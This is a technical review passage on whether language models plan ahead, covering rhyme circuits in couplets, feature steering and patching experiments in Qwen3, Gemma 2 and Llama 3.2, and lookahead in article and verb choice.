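> Hope flickers where the shadows laid,

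Two groups of features matter at the end of the first line, one that marks the end of a line of poetry and one that represents the rhyme sound "-ayed". The rhyme shows little sign of affecting the words the model chooses at the start of the second line.

About halfway through the second line, a group of "near end of line" features becomes active. These features make attention heads attend to the end of the first line, which end-of-line features mark. The heads copy the rhyme sound from there into the second line. The sound features stay active until the model writes "laid", and end-of-line features then make it finish the line.

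The wording of the couplet fits this account. "Where the shadows laid" is not quite grammatical, since "laid" normally needs an object, and it reads as if the model chose the last word late. A model that had planned from the start to end on "laid" might have found a phrase that suited it, or chosen "played" instead. But one awkward line is weak evidence, because people also bend grammar to get a rhyme.

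A label such as "-ayed" simplifies the rhyme features. Qwen3 tends to represent the sound with separate features for the vowel and the final "d", and the tokens that activate them most are often word fragments with varied spellings. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues similarly found that, for words that rhyme with "bent", features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es" appeared alongside dedicated "-ent" features. They could not tell whether models combine several rough clues or whether the transcoders split a single representation.

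In either case, the usual graph for Qwen3 has features for a sound where the Claude graph had features for the words "rabbit" and "habit". Qwen3 may have a feature for "laid" at the end of the first line that the transcoder didn't learn. But the sound features are enough to explain the ending, and they are consistent with a model that selects the final word only when it reaches that position.

### Testing why attention looks back

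The graph alone supports only part of this account, because it treats attention patterns as frozen and so does not show why the heads attended to the first line.

How much a head attends to an earlier position depends on how well a query vector from the current position matches a key vector from the earlier one. Hanna and Ameisen proposed that the near-end features shape the query and the end-of-line features shape the key. If so, suppressing either group should stop the model from finding the rhyme.

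The team classed a feature as end-of-line if at least seven of the ten tokens that activate it most come directly before a line break, and as near-end if at least seven come two to four tokens before one. They multiplied the strength of these features by 5 or −5 and observed the effect on the second line.

| Change | Where | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-line features × 5 | Early in the second line and at every later token | The line ends early |
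| End-of-line features × −5 | After a finished couplet and at every later token | The model keeps writing instead of ending the line |
| End-of-line features × −5 | End of the first line | Fewer than 20% of couplets rhyme |
| Near-end features × 5 | Early in the second line and at every later token | A rhyme comes more than two tokens early |
| Near-end features × −5 | Throughout the second line | Fewer than 20% of couplets rhyme |

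The effects on rhyming hold for every model except the smallest. All the couplets in these tests rhymed before the change, so a rate below 20% is a drop of more than 80 percentage points.

Suppressing the end-of-line features on the first line might have stopped the model from treating the text as verse, which would also stop it from rhyming. Hanna and Ameisen read the resulting lines and found them as fluent as before, so general damage is unlikely. Strengthening the near-end features gives more specific evidence, because it adds rhymes instead of removing them. Sometimes the model produced several in a row, as though a rhyme were due at every word, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

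They also tested the attention heads directly, choosing the five whose attention to the end of the first line fell most when they suppressed the near-end features. They then left those features alone and redirected only these heads' attention from the end of the first line to the first token of the prompt. Rhyming again fell far below its original level, though it stayed 20 to 30 percentage points higher than when they suppressed the near-end features. These heads therefore account for part of the rhyming, and other heads or features probably account for the rest.

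In Gemma 3 27B, five attention heads copy rhyme information to the newline token before the second line begins. The Qwen3 circuit instead leaves this information at the end of the first line and retrieves it shortly before the rhyme is due. That would explain why Ma and Rui could change the rhyme in Qwen3 14B by patching the cue word but almost never by patching the newline.

Because the circuit looks back late in the line, it leaves room for a little preparation at the end but hardly any for choosing how the line begins. If each word is a single token, and the final comma with its line break is another, the positions two to four tokens before the break in the example are "where", "the" and "shadows". A sound that arrives at "where" could influence "the" and "shadows" as well as "laid".

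### Giving the line a different rhyme

To test whether the sound features at the end of the first line control the couplet's ending, Hanna and Ameisen replaced them with those of another couplet. They identified these features automatically, using the ten tokens that activate each feature most. All ten must be shorter than five characters, no token may appear more than five times, and at least seven must start with the same vowel or end with the same consonant. Most features that pass are real sound features, but the rule misses a fair number of others.

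For each couplet, they multiplied the original rhyme features by −3. They then picked a random couplet with a different rhyme, multiplied the strengths of its rhyme features by 7 and added them. They chose both numbers by hand after trying several settings. If $z$ holds the original feature strengths and $z'$ the altered ones, the library adds

$$\Delta = W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$$

to the feed-forward layer's output. Going from 1 to −3 times the original strength means subtracting four times what the feature normally contributes. As in Claude, then, the intervention pushes the model well beyond the range of its ordinary activity.

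In the 8B and 14B models, about 40% of the new lines rhymed with the inserted sound. Up to 60% matched at least its vowel, which makes sense if the rule sometimes found the vowel feature but missed the consonant feature. The smaller models followed the new rhyme less often.

A fair ceiling for the steering's 40% success rate lies somewhere between 60% and 100%. Hanna and Ameisen compare the 40% with the 60% of couplets that Qwen3 14B rhymes without steering, which would make steering about two-thirds as effective as an ordinary cue word. But the 60% covers all 985 first lines, while the steering used only couplets that the model had already rhymed, so the success rate without steering on those couplets was 100% by selection. The ceiling is below 100% because a model that can rhyme with "stayed" may still struggle to rhyme with a sound from another poem.

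The steering results probably understate how much the rhyme features matter, because any features the rule missed kept their original strength and still pushed the line towards its old ending. Average-difference vectors don't depend on finding every feature, which may be one reason Maar and colleagues could usually steer a model to a new rhyme about as reliably as it rhymed without steering.

### Which token the steering changed

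Hanna and Ameisen describe the steered position only as the end of the first line and do not mention a newline token. In the related attention tests, they picked the end-of-line features by their activity on the first line's last word, where they also locate the rhyme features. The steering therefore most likely acted on the cue word.

This weakens the comparison with Claude, where Lindsey and colleagues changed features at the newline. Replacing an "-ayed" feature on "stayed" with an "-ight" feature may just be equivalent to changing the cue word.

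The 40% result still meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition of forward planning and confirms that the features do what their labels suggest. But it does not show that Qwen3 stores a rhyme anywhere other than on the word that sets it.

### Swapping the words before the rhyme

Steering also changed earlier words in the larger models' lines, but this is evidence of backward planning only if the new words suit the new rhyme better than the old words did. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by swapping the contexts, meaning all the words of the second line except the last.

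Suppose steering from "-ayed" to "-ight" changed the example to "Hope flickers in the fading light". The steered context would be "Hope flickers in the fading", and the original context would be "Hope flickers where the shadows". The word "light" follows easily from the first, whereas the second would need a less natural "-ight" word, such as "fight". If Qwen3 chooses earlier words to set up its rhyme, it should produce the new rhyme more often after the steered context than after the original one.

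The team kept the first line in the prompt and had each model complete both contexts. They counted new rhymes with steering and original rhymes without it.

| Words before the rhyme | Steering | Rhyme counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered context | On | New | About the same as with the original context |
| Original context | On | New | About the same as with the steered context |
| Original context | Off | Original | Nearly 100% |
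| Steered context | Off | Original | Nearly 60% |

The words the model wrote under steering therefore gave it no clear advantage in reaching the new rhyme. In the invented example, "where the shadows" would lead to an "-ight" word as often as "in the fading" would.

The original words led to the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time, compared with nearly 60%, which seems to favour backward planning. But Hanna and Ameisen point out that they had selected couplets that rhymed, which inflates the higher figure. If the models again took their most likely token, that figure has an even simpler explanation, because a model given its own line without the last word, with nothing else changed, will write the same last word again.

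The same reasoning applies to the steered context with steering on, where the model is also completing its own line under the conditions in which it wrote it, so its success rate should be close to the 40% from the previous test. The original context with steering on is more informative. Steering could affect only what came after the old words, and it still produced the new rhyme about as often. The changes in the middle of the line were apparently not needed for the new rhyme.

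This does not prove that Qwen3 never prepares a rhyme. Steering failed in more than half of the couplets even in the larger models, and the comparison appears to include those failures. Lines that never reached the new rhyme would not be expected to fit it, so including them would dilute any advantage in the lines where steering worked. It would also raise the last figure in the table, because some of those lines may have kept their original ending. A sharper test would have included only the couplets where steering succeeded.

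The results from the 8B and 14B models are also slight evidence of preparation. After the steered context, these models produced the new rhyme somewhat more often, and the old rhyme somewhat less often, than the smaller models did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models lack strong backward planning, and the test can support little more than that. The look-back circuit makes this conclusion more plausible, because a rhyme sound that reaches the second line late has few words left to influence.

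Tracing backwards from the middle of the line would be a more direct test. Lindsey and colleagues traced back from "like" in the carrot couplet and found "rabbit" features among its causes. Hanna and Ameisen traced back only from the rhyming word in their couplets. A graph traced from "shadows" could show whether the "-ayed" features contributed to the choice of that word, but not whether they did so by changing attention.

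### Phrases that lead to one word

In the graphs for a small minority of Qwen3 14B's couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features that promote one particular word, which they call "say X" features, alongside features for a rhyme sound. These graphs were closer to the Claude result. The "say X" features often appeared with rhymes that need a few words before them. In one graph, a "say night" feature helped to produce the whole phrase "in the night".

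A "say night" feature counts as planning only if it also brings about the words that lead to "night". Finding the feature just before "night" is not enough, since any model has to promote a word when it writes it. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether "say X" features have this earlier effect in prose, where no rhyme would interfere. They had the models continue 100 short openings from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, while strengthening these features. For each model, they used the ten words with the most "say X" features and set those features to 3, 5 or 7 times their original strength.

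In one story, a girl named Mia goes for a walk and sees a cat. Without steering, she starts to follow it. Strengthening the "say night" features changes the sentence to "She saw a cat in the night". Strengthening "say dream" features often produces "recurring dream" or "American dream".

The dream examples are more convincing. "Recurring" suits "dream" and few other nouns, whereas "in the" could just as well precede "garden" or "house". In both cases the preparation covers only one or two words.

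Hanna and Ameisen counted a continuation as a full success if it contained the word X, made sense up to that point and had changed the preceding words to suit X. A program checked for the word. A Claude model judged whether the text made sense, and agreed with human labels on 80% of a sample of 100. The researchers judged the last condition themselves on a sample of 100 outputs per model. A sentence about "a recurring dream" passed if the original had nothing similar, but a sentence in which X only replaced another word did not.

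Strengthening the features often made X appear, and more often in larger models. Larger models were also more likely to adapt the words before X, although their text was no more coherent. Full successes were rare, and Qwen3 14B had the highest success rate, at about 10%. Strengthening the features too much could make a model write X where it didn't fit, or write nothing but X.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the features work by promoting familiar phrases that end in X, though they describe their uncertainty about this as rather high. If they are right, the mechanism can help produce stock phrases such as "in the night" but not unusual ones such as "like a starving rabbit". The same paper reports clearer preparation one word ahead, in the choice between "a" and "an", so Qwen3 also adjusts words to what follows outside couplets.

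The TinyStories test shows what "say X" features can do when strengthened, but not what they normally do in a poem. To test their normal role, one could suppress "say night" in the couplets that end in "in the night" and check whether "in the" also disappears. Another option is to look for such features in a model known to use the newline. Hanna and colleagues now list transcoders for Gemma 3 models up to 27B among those that circuit-tracer supports, so the same method could be used to trace couplets in Gemma 3 27B.

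## Feature tests in the smallest models: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B

In the Qwen3 experiments, the smallest models rhymed least often and were the hardest to steer. Two studies, one by Nainani and colleagues and one by Jacopin, used learned features to look for planned words in small models from other families, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Neither found a plan at the newline. Jacopin first reported replicating the Claude result, then corrected the claim because the intervention had worked only at the token just before the rhyme.

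### Searching for features that point to later words

For Nainani and colleagues, a planning feature must point to a later word, and subtracting it must change the next token, change a token in between and remove the later word. Testing every feature this way would take far too long. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and the team's sparse autoencoders have 16,384 features per layer, so a text of 100 tokens gives about 43 million combinations of layer, feature and position (ten times the figure in their paper). They narrow the search in five steps, which they repeat for each token the model writes:

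1. Find the circuit for the next token. They estimate how much each feature contributed to the model's choice, then keep the smallest set that preserves at least 60% of the original prediction when they set all other features to zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations.
2. Keep the features that point to a later word. A feature stays if one of its top output tokens appears later in the text the model wrote. The team groups features that share a layer, a position and a later word, which gives clusters of about 50.
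3. Suppress each cluster. They subtract all its directions at once, at several strengths, and let the model write the rest again. The cluster remains a candidate if it meets the three conditions and the new text still makes sense.
4. Find the earliest moment. They work backwards through the positions where a surviving cluster is active, to find the first one at which suppression still has these effects.
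5. Check for improvisation. They test the other features at the position just before the later word. Features that matter only there count as improvisation.

The first step relies on an approximation, because removing features one at a time would be too slow. If $a$ is the strength of a feature and $m$ is the probability of the token the model chose, the estimated effect of removing the feature is

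$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(a) = -a\cdot\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\alpha_k a}$$

The $\alpha_k$ are ten evenly spaced fractions between 0 and 1. The formula averages the slope of $m$ at ten strengths between zero and the feature's actual strength, then multiplies the average by the size of the change.

### "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit"

The team gave the carrot prompt to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They ran the search on each token before "habit" and found no feature that passed both tests.

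Nainani and colleagues then read through the circuit for "habit" by hand, about 26,000 features. One group was active on fragments of sound, such as "/t/" and "/et/". Another was active on expressions of compulsion, such as "had to grab" and "must". These two groups may be enough to explain the ending, since "habit" rhymes with "grab it" and names something a person can't stop doing. The features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last step. Suppressing them earlier did not change the middle of the line, whereas suppressing "rabbit" in Claude did. The researchers therefore adopted improvisation as their working hypothesis.

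The wording fits that hypothesis, since "crunchy" describes a carrot much better than a habit. The same search also found planning features when Gemma 2 2B wrote code, so the method can detect planning in this model.

However, the conclusion about poetry is based on a single couplet. Anthropic's researchers found planned-word features in Claude for only about half of the poems they investigated, so one poem can't establish whether Gemma 2 2B ever plans a rhyme.

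The search could also have missed a plan in this couplet. The sparse autoencoders covered only the outputs of feed-forward layers. Ma and Rui found that in Gemma 3 27B, attention heads bring the rhyme to the newline, and replacing the feed-forward outputs there switched no rhymes. If Gemma 2 2B stored a rhyme in the same way, these autoencoders might miss it. The team also used public autoencoders trained on the base model, not the tuned one. Such autoencoders usually work on tuned models too, but may fit them less well.

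### From "about" to "around"

Jacopin followed the Claude experiment more closely by suppressing features for the expected rhyme and injecting a feature for another word at each token in turn. One prompt for Gemma 2 2B was a four-line poem missing only its last word. The first three lines end in "night", "light" and "about", and the fourth reads "And found a hidden passage".

The first two lines are a priming couplet that rhymes internally but not with "about". Jacopin used the base version of the model, which rhymes only with such priming. Wrapping the rhyming words in the HTML tag for strong emphasis raised the model's rhyme rate from 78% to 81%, perhaps because it had learned from poems on web pages.

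Jacopin had a single consumer graphics card, which could not run any of the tools for making attribution graphs with these transcoders. Jacopin instead compared the output direction of each of the transcoder's 425,984 features with the vectors for all the tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. For 287 features, the closest token was an ordinary English word. Sorting these words by pronunciation gave 35 rhyme groups, including one with "found", "round", "around" and "ground".

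For the poem above, Jacopin pushed down two "-out" features and added the "around" feature, all at one token. "Around" does not rhyme with "about", so it breaks the rhyme if it appears, as "green" does in the carrot couplet. Intervening at any token except the last left the probability of "around" near 0.00000005. Intervening at the last token, the space after "passage", raised it to 0.457.

Jacopin repeated the sweep with four poems and 34 alternative rhyme groups, for a total of 136 pairs. The injected word's probability was highest at the final token in 95 pairs, or 70%. Most effects were tiny. The probability never reached one in a million in 98 pairs, and it reached 10% in only nine. In a later reanalysis, Jacopin excluded the pairs in which no position stood out from the noise. All 82 remaining pairs peaked at the final token.

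The earlier paper compares this 70% with the 70% success rate in Claude, but the two numbers measure different things. The Claude figure is the share of lines that ended in an injected word. Jacopin's figure is the share of sweeps that peaked at the final token, including those in which the injected word remained extremely unlikely.

In Llama 3.2 1B, 36 of 44 pairs peaked at the final token. In the main example, three lines ended in "tree", "free" and "sea", and the fourth read "There is so much we cannot". Injecting a feature for "that" raised the word's probability to 0.777, even though "that" neither rhymes with the earlier lines nor fits the grammar of the fourth.

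### Why the last token responds

Raising a word's probability by injecting its feature just before the model outputs the next word is weak evidence of planning. After the last layer, the model scores each word $v$ by multiplying the vector $h$ at the final position with an output vector $u_v$ for that word. Leaving out the layers in between and a rescaling step, adding a feature's direction $d$ with strength $s$ changes the score to

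$$u_v\cdot(h+s\,d) = u_v\cdot h + s\,(u_v\cdot d)$$

Jacopin had chosen the "around" feature because its direction matches the vector for "around", so this choice makes the last term large for that word. Raising the probability of "around" from 5 in 100 million to 0.457 requires its score to rise by about 17 relative to the other words. A strong enough push can produce that rise regardless of what the model was about to write.

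At an earlier token, the same push makes "around" more likely as the next word, but the prompt already contains the next word, so this has no effect on the text. An injection at the newline can reach the end of the line only if attention heads at later tokens copy it forward. The sweep therefore compares a direct path to the output with a much less direct one, and would peak at the final token whether or not the model plans.

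A reviewer raised this objection to an early version of Jacopin's follow-up paper, which appeared in September 2026. To test it, Jacopin replaced the injected feature with each of ten random features from the same layer and measured how likely each made the token it most strongly promotes. The effect peaked at the final token for all ten features in Gemma 2 2B and for nine of ten in Llama 3.2 1B. The location of the peak is therefore mostly a general property of injected features.

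The size of the effect is more specific to the real features. No random feature raised the probability of its own token above 0.000004 in Gemma 2 2B or 0.003 in Llama 3.2 1B, while the real features reached 0.48 and 0.85 at the best steering strength. Jacopin selected the real features because they are unusually good at making the model write a particular word.

Jacopin also found that the steering features were not active at the final token before the intervention. In Claude, suppressing "rabbit" acted on a feature that was already active. In Jacopin's experiment, the model had no active "-out" feature to suppress, so negative steering only pushed the output away from "-out" words. The experiment shows how strongly these directions can affect the output, but not how the model chooses its rhymes.

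A feature that directly promotes the next word should work best right before that word, but in Claude the injected "green" feature worked only at the newline. So the features in Claude were probably of another kind, which later parts of the model turn into a word where it is needed.

### How Jacopin corrected the replication claim

In March 2026, the development plan for Jacopin's software library, *candle-mi 0.1.3*, listed two successful replications of Anthropic's position sweep, one in Gemma 2 2B and one in Llama 3.2 1B. The first version of the paper followed in April and presented the result as a replication of Claude's planning site. It used the term "planning site" for the final token of the prompt.

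The second version, from July 2026, opens with a note that lists six corrections. The most important concerns where steering works. Jacopin now states that Claude's planning site is the newline between the lines, whereas the effective position in the small models is the final prompt token, and that the newline is "causally inert" in these models. Steering works at a single position in both Claude and the small models, and Jacopin now calls the small models' position the "commitment site".

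This result supports little of the original claim, because a model that improvises every rhyme would produce it too. In Jacopin's prompts, no words come between the effective token and the rhyme, so the model cannot choose words that lead up to an ending.

A second correction fixed a programming error. Jacopin's code had given the transcoder the vector that leaves a feed-forward layer instead of the one that enters it. Three rhyme features had therefore appeared active at the final token, at strengths of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36, but all three were at zero with the correct input. Jacopin found the mistake by checking whether the transcoder could reproduce the layer's output. With the correct input, its prediction pointed in nearly the same direction as the real output (cosine similarity of 0.945 in layer 25), while with the wrong input it did worse than predicting zero. The error doesn't affect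 the steering results, because steering uses only the features' output directions.

Jacopin also dropped the word "first", because Hanna and Ameisen had already used transcoders to study rhymes in Qwen3. Jacopin also weakened a claim about how many layers a model needs to commit to a rhyme, making it a hypothesis. The other changes fix citations, relabel some numbers and define the paper's central term, "prolepsis", as an early decision that later layers never reverse.

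### Six failed methods and the case for transcoders

The first version claimed that transcoders are necessary. Its evidence was that six other methods of changing the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, including the contrastive vectors, never made the target word the model's top prediction.

| Method | What Jacopin inserted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest activation | The features most active on rhyming prompts | The features stood for topics, such as the outdoors |
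| Match to the target word | Features whose output direction best matched the word | Nonsense at high strengths, or words on related topics |
| Both criteria | Features that were active and matched the word | Almost no feature met both criteria |
| Several layers | The same features, held active across layers | A stronger push towards the same topics |
| Contrastive vectors | Average differences between rhyme groups | No success in 2,520 trials |
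| Activation patching | Activity from a prompt with another rhyme | The original word's score fell by 9.72, but the target word did not come first |

Jacopin calls these residual-stream methods, in contrast to steering with transcoder features. But the first four also inject transcoder features, so their failure can't show that transcoders are necessary. The second method picks features in much the same way as the one that later worked, by comparing each feature's output direction with the vectors for words.

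Jacopin identifies two other differences. None of the six methods suppressed the natural rhyme while promoting the new one. All six also counted a success only if the target word ranked first, so a rise in its probability from 5 in 100 million to almost a half could still have counted as a failure. Because the successful experiment changed both the intervention and the measure of success, it is hard to tell how much the choice of features contributed.

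Jacopin limited the claim to these six methods because of results from Maar and colleagues. Their standard was also easier to meet, since they counted any word in the target rhyme family. The narrower claim is safer, but the revised paper still contains a paragraph headed "Planning requires CLTs (cross-layer transcoders) to observe".

The follow-up gives further reasons to treat a failed feature search as weak evidence. In Llama 3.2 1B, Jacopin found that a per-layer transcoder raised the injected word's probability by 0.986, while the cross-layer transcoder had almost no effect. After Jacopin changed the rule for ranking the cross-layer features, the cross-layer transcoder raised the probability by about 0.9. In Qwen3 0.6B, replacing a single injected feature increased the effect from 3.5 times the baseline probability to 33,860 times, though the word's probability was still only 0.009.

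### Steering before the model writes the line

The September paper reports the newline experiments promised in the July note. It covers seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, including some with two small Qwen3 models. Jacopin first checked whether the newline contained features for the coming rhyme. Jacopin counted how many of the active features at each newline, at some mid-line tokens and at the final token point towards the expected rhyming words. In Gemma 2 2B, none of the active features at the newlines did so, compared with 0.28% at the mid-line tokens. In Llama 3.2 1B, the shares were 1.02% at the newlines and 2.06% at the mid-line tokens. None of the seven combinations had a clear concentration at the newline. The count used only one prompt for each combination, and it would miss a plan in features that don't point directly to rhyming words.

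The main weakness of the original sweep was that the last line was already written. Jacopin fixed this in a more demanding test by cutting each poem off at the newline after its third line, steering at that newline and letting the model write the whole fourth line. If the injected feature could set a plan, the fourth line should end in the new rhyme.

In Gemma 2 2B, injecting "around" made it the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples but hardly changed how the lines ended. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", opens with the injected word and still rhymes with "about". In Llama 3.2 1B, the injected "that" came first in 470 of 540 lines, and only four lines ended in a word that rhymes with it. The feature thus makes its word more likely to come next, as the account of the final-token peak predicts. In Claude, by contrast, injecting "green" at the newline produced lines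 ending in "green".

In Gemma 2 2B, 21 of the 720 lines ended in an "-ound" word without steering, and 38 did with steering. Some of these lines ended in "around" itself rather than a new rhyme. Excluding those lines, the counts are 17 and 23, a difference that could easily be chance.

The safer conclusion is that steering at the newline had no clear effect on the rhyme. Jacopin argues that it removed the genuine "-ound" endings, because none remain once lines containing "around" anywhere are excluded. But steering put "around" into 703 lines, so only 17 steered lines remain. That is too few to support the claim, because at the unsteered rate fewer than one of them would end in "-ound". With the full set of samples, Jacopin could have detected a shift in about 6% of lines for this transcoder and about 2% for Llama 3.2 1B, so an effect as large as Claude's 70% would have been obvious.

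The result still depends on which features were tested. Jacopin selected features that promote particular words, but the model may use other features to set or hold a plan.

### Patching the newline in Gemma 2 2B

To avoid this problem, Jacopin used activation patching, which needs no features or choice of strength. Each test used two poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. Jacopin copied the model's activity at the newline from one poem into the other, either one layer at a time or in all layers at once, and let the model write the whole fourth line. Ma and Rui had supplied the first three words of that line in their patching experiments.

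With all layers patched, 11 of 1,260 lines ended with the inserted rhyme, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could be due to chance. The poem's own rhyme was about as common with the patch (384 lines) as without it (357).

Those 357 lines are 28% of the total, roughly the most a perfect patch could have achieved, because the model misses its rhyme in most lines. But 11 lines are less than 1% of the total. Llama 3.2 1B rhymed in at most 8% of lines on poems of this form, too few for a useful test, so the patching result covers only Gemma 2 2B.

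The newline contains some trace of the cue word. Its activity differed between the paired poems, and after patching, the model opened its line with the other poem's cue word 33 times, compared with 4 times without the patch. This information could therefore affect the next word, but it had no measurable influence on the rhyme. Ma and Rui also found, in most of their models, that the newline contained information that did not control the rhyme.

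This is the best evidence against a plan at the newline in Gemma 2 2B, because it does not depend on finding the right features. It agrees with what Nainani and colleagues found in the one couplet they examined, although they used the tuned model and Jacopin used the base model. Maar and colleagues found a strong newline effect in the larger Gemma 2 9B.

If the newline does not supply the rhyme, the model probably attends back to the cue word when the rhyme is due, and an attention measurement in the earlier paper fits this explanation. When Gemma 2 2B was about to write the last word of a line, one head in layer 21 gave 32% of its attention to a token that Jacopin labels the planning site. Counting through the "about" poem suggests that this token is the word "about" itself, not the token with that label in the sweep. Steering lowered the head's attention to the token to 27%, which Jacopin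 took as a sign that the head carries the planned rhyme to the output. But improvisation would also require a head that attends to the cue word at the end of the line, and this head resembles the circuit that Hanna and Ameisen traced in Qwen3. The measurement comes from a single prompt, and Jacopin did not test whether the model still rhymes when this head cannot attend to the cue word.

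## Looking one or a few tokens ahead: articles, verbs and code

Several of the models that show no sign of storing a rhyme at the line break do prepare for closer words. English articles provide a simple test, because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the first sound of the next word. A model that reliably writes "an accountant" must have some information about "accountant", or at least its first sound, one token early. Hanna and Ameisen tested this choice and two similar ones in the Qwen3 models whose couplets they traced.

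### From "accountant" to "an"

Their dataset has 458 descriptions of professions and other concrete nouns, of which 353 take "a" and 105 take "an". Each prompt starts with a finished example, because otherwise the models often don't write an article at all:

> Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is

Qwen3 14B continues with "an". In the attribution graph for that choice, features for "accountant" are active at the last token, "is". They activate features that promote "accountant" or its first piece, "acc", as an output, which in turn activate features that promote "an". Like the "green" feature in Claude, the "accountant" features seem to represent the word in general, not just when the model is about to write it.

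The 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a". The share of nouns requiring "an" for which the model chose it rose steadily through 4B and 8B and passed 80% at 14B. Even the smallest models usually named the expected noun when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, so failure to predict the noun explains only some of the errors.

To test whether the noun features cause the choice of article, the researchers identified them automatically for each prompt. A feature counted if it was active at "is" and either promoted the noun or had the noun in at least five of the ten texts that activate it most. When a model had chosen the correct article, setting these features to zero made that article less likely. When it had chosen the wrong one, multiplying the features by five made the correct article much more likely. As a control, the researchers did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen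 active features. Zeroing these occasionally made the correct article somewhat less likely, but boosting them did not make it more likely.

Both changes affected almost only the nouns that take "an". "A" is more common, so a model can write "a biologist" by default without first identifying the noun. The evidence of lookahead therefore comes from cases where the model has to write "an" instead.

Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which suggests that they have the same mechanism but don't always activate it. When these models wrongly wrote "a", far fewer noun features were active than when they correctly wrote "an".

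A simpler explanation is that the "accountant" features happen to promote "an" directly, as Jacopin's "around" feature promoted "around". Combined with a general tendency to write an article after "is", this could be enough to select the right article. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while holding all other features at their original values, so that only the direct effect remained. Zeroing the features then did less harm, and boosting them lowered the probability of the correct article about as often as it raised it. Most of the effect therefore passes through later features, as the graph suggests.

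These interventions measured only the effect on the article. Evidence about the noun comes from a separate test in which the researchers strengthened the planning features while the models continued children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun, but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. Hanna and Ameisen take this as further evidence that the features don't promote the article directly. It also means that an active noun feature doesn't always make the model prepare for the noun.

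### "There are 1 dog"

The second choice, between "is" and "are", depends on arithmetic. The models had to repeat and finish a text such as "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there". The text should continue with "is" if one animal remains and "are" otherwise. The third choice is between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", which depend on the gender of the noun. One prompt describes a sea animal with eight tentacles, and the answer is "el pulpo", the octopus.

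| Choice | Prompts | Rarer form, by model size | Effect of changing the planning features |
|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | 458 | "an": never at 0.6B and 1.7B, over 80% at 14B | Strong, on "an" only |
| is / are | 360 | "is": fails at 0.6B and 1.7B, just below chance at 4B, perfect from 8B | Strong, on "is" only |
| el / la | 411 | "la": improves with size, never above 60% | Little |

The small models could do the subtraction, since every model gave the correct number when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb. Given the wrong verb, the smaller models still gave the correct number and wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog". They may work out the number only when they have to write it, the same improvisation that other researchers suspect in rhymes. The 14B and 32B models were more sensitive to the verb, and tended to write "1" after an incorrect "is" to match it.

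In Spanish, the interventions failed mainly because there were few planning features to change. Those the researchers found often represented the English word, which has no grammatical gender. The researchers suggest that Qwen3 is not good enough at Spanish, since it is strongest in English and Chinese.

They therefore also tried Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, somewhat like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Using ten sentences, they suppressed the features for one sentence's noun and added those for another's. The measure word changed to match the new noun in about 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. About half of this effect remained when they blocked indirect effects, possibly because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. The Chinese result is therefore weaker evidence of a separate planning step than the English results.

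### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested articles in all 23 of their models without transcoders. They chose ten pairs of similar nouns, such as "elephant" and "whale", in which one noun takes "an" and the other "a". Steering in both directions gave 20 ordered pairs. They built each steering vector as they did for rhymes, from the average difference between 13 questions that strongly suggest one noun and 13 that suggest the other. They tested the vectors on five more questions for each noun and on seven neutral questions for each pair, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

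They steered at a single token, which could be the last word of the question, the question mark or the line break after it. For each model, they used the layer and position that worked best. The best position was usually the last word, but for Llama and Qwen models on neutral questions it was the question mark.

In all 23 models, steering from "elephant" towards "whale" made answers with "an" less common and answers with "a" more common. The intended noun also became more common, but it still appeared much less often than it does when the question naturally suggests it. The effect on nouns was larger for neutral questions. Maar and colleagues suggest that information about the answer is spread over several tokens and layers, so changing one of them is not enough.

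This experiment covers many more models than Hanna and Ameisen's, but it doesn't show whether the vector changes the noun first or the article first, because the two nouns in every pair take different articles. The vector might push the model towards "a" directly, and once the model has written "a", "whale" fits better than "elephant". Steering between two nouns that take the same article, such as "elephant" and "owl", would show whether the vector can change the noun without changing the article.

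Maar and colleagues addressed this problem in their smaller is/are experiment on Gemma 3 27B, where typing "is" into the prompt never changed the number from 3 to 1. But steering rarely changed it either, succeeding 9% of the time on average. On one question about lost keys, steering produced "is" in 93% of answers and "1" in 58%. If that question was among the ten in the test set, it accounts for most of the average effect. In the other direction, steering changed the verb to "are" in 53% of answers but never changed the number to 3, which is also what would happen if the vector only favoured plural verbs.

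### Is "an accountant" one long token?

One objection to the article experiments is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit that spans more than one token. Choosing "an" would then be the first step in writing that unit and would involve no plan. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where the models also plan. Their reply is reasonable, though a model could still have learned "is 1" as a common pair.

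Their tests with the wrong article also count against the objection, because they show that the noun can appear without its usual article. When forced to continue after the wrong article, the best models still produced the expected noun in 30% to 40% of cases, resulting in phrases like "a accountant".

Better evidence comes from words that no model has seen before. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 3 1B. They first looked in the embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before its first layer, for a direction $d$ that separates words starting with a vowel sound from words starting with a consonant sound. They fitted $d$ to ordinary words and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university", whose first letter suggests the wrong kind of sound. Across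 the three models, it classified 129 of 132 exceptions correctly.

They then made 500 artificial tokens. For each one, they sampled a vector $z$ that resembled the embeddings of real words, removed its component along $d$ and added back a chosen amount $\alpha$:

$$z(\alpha) = z - (z\cdot d)\,d + \alpha d$$

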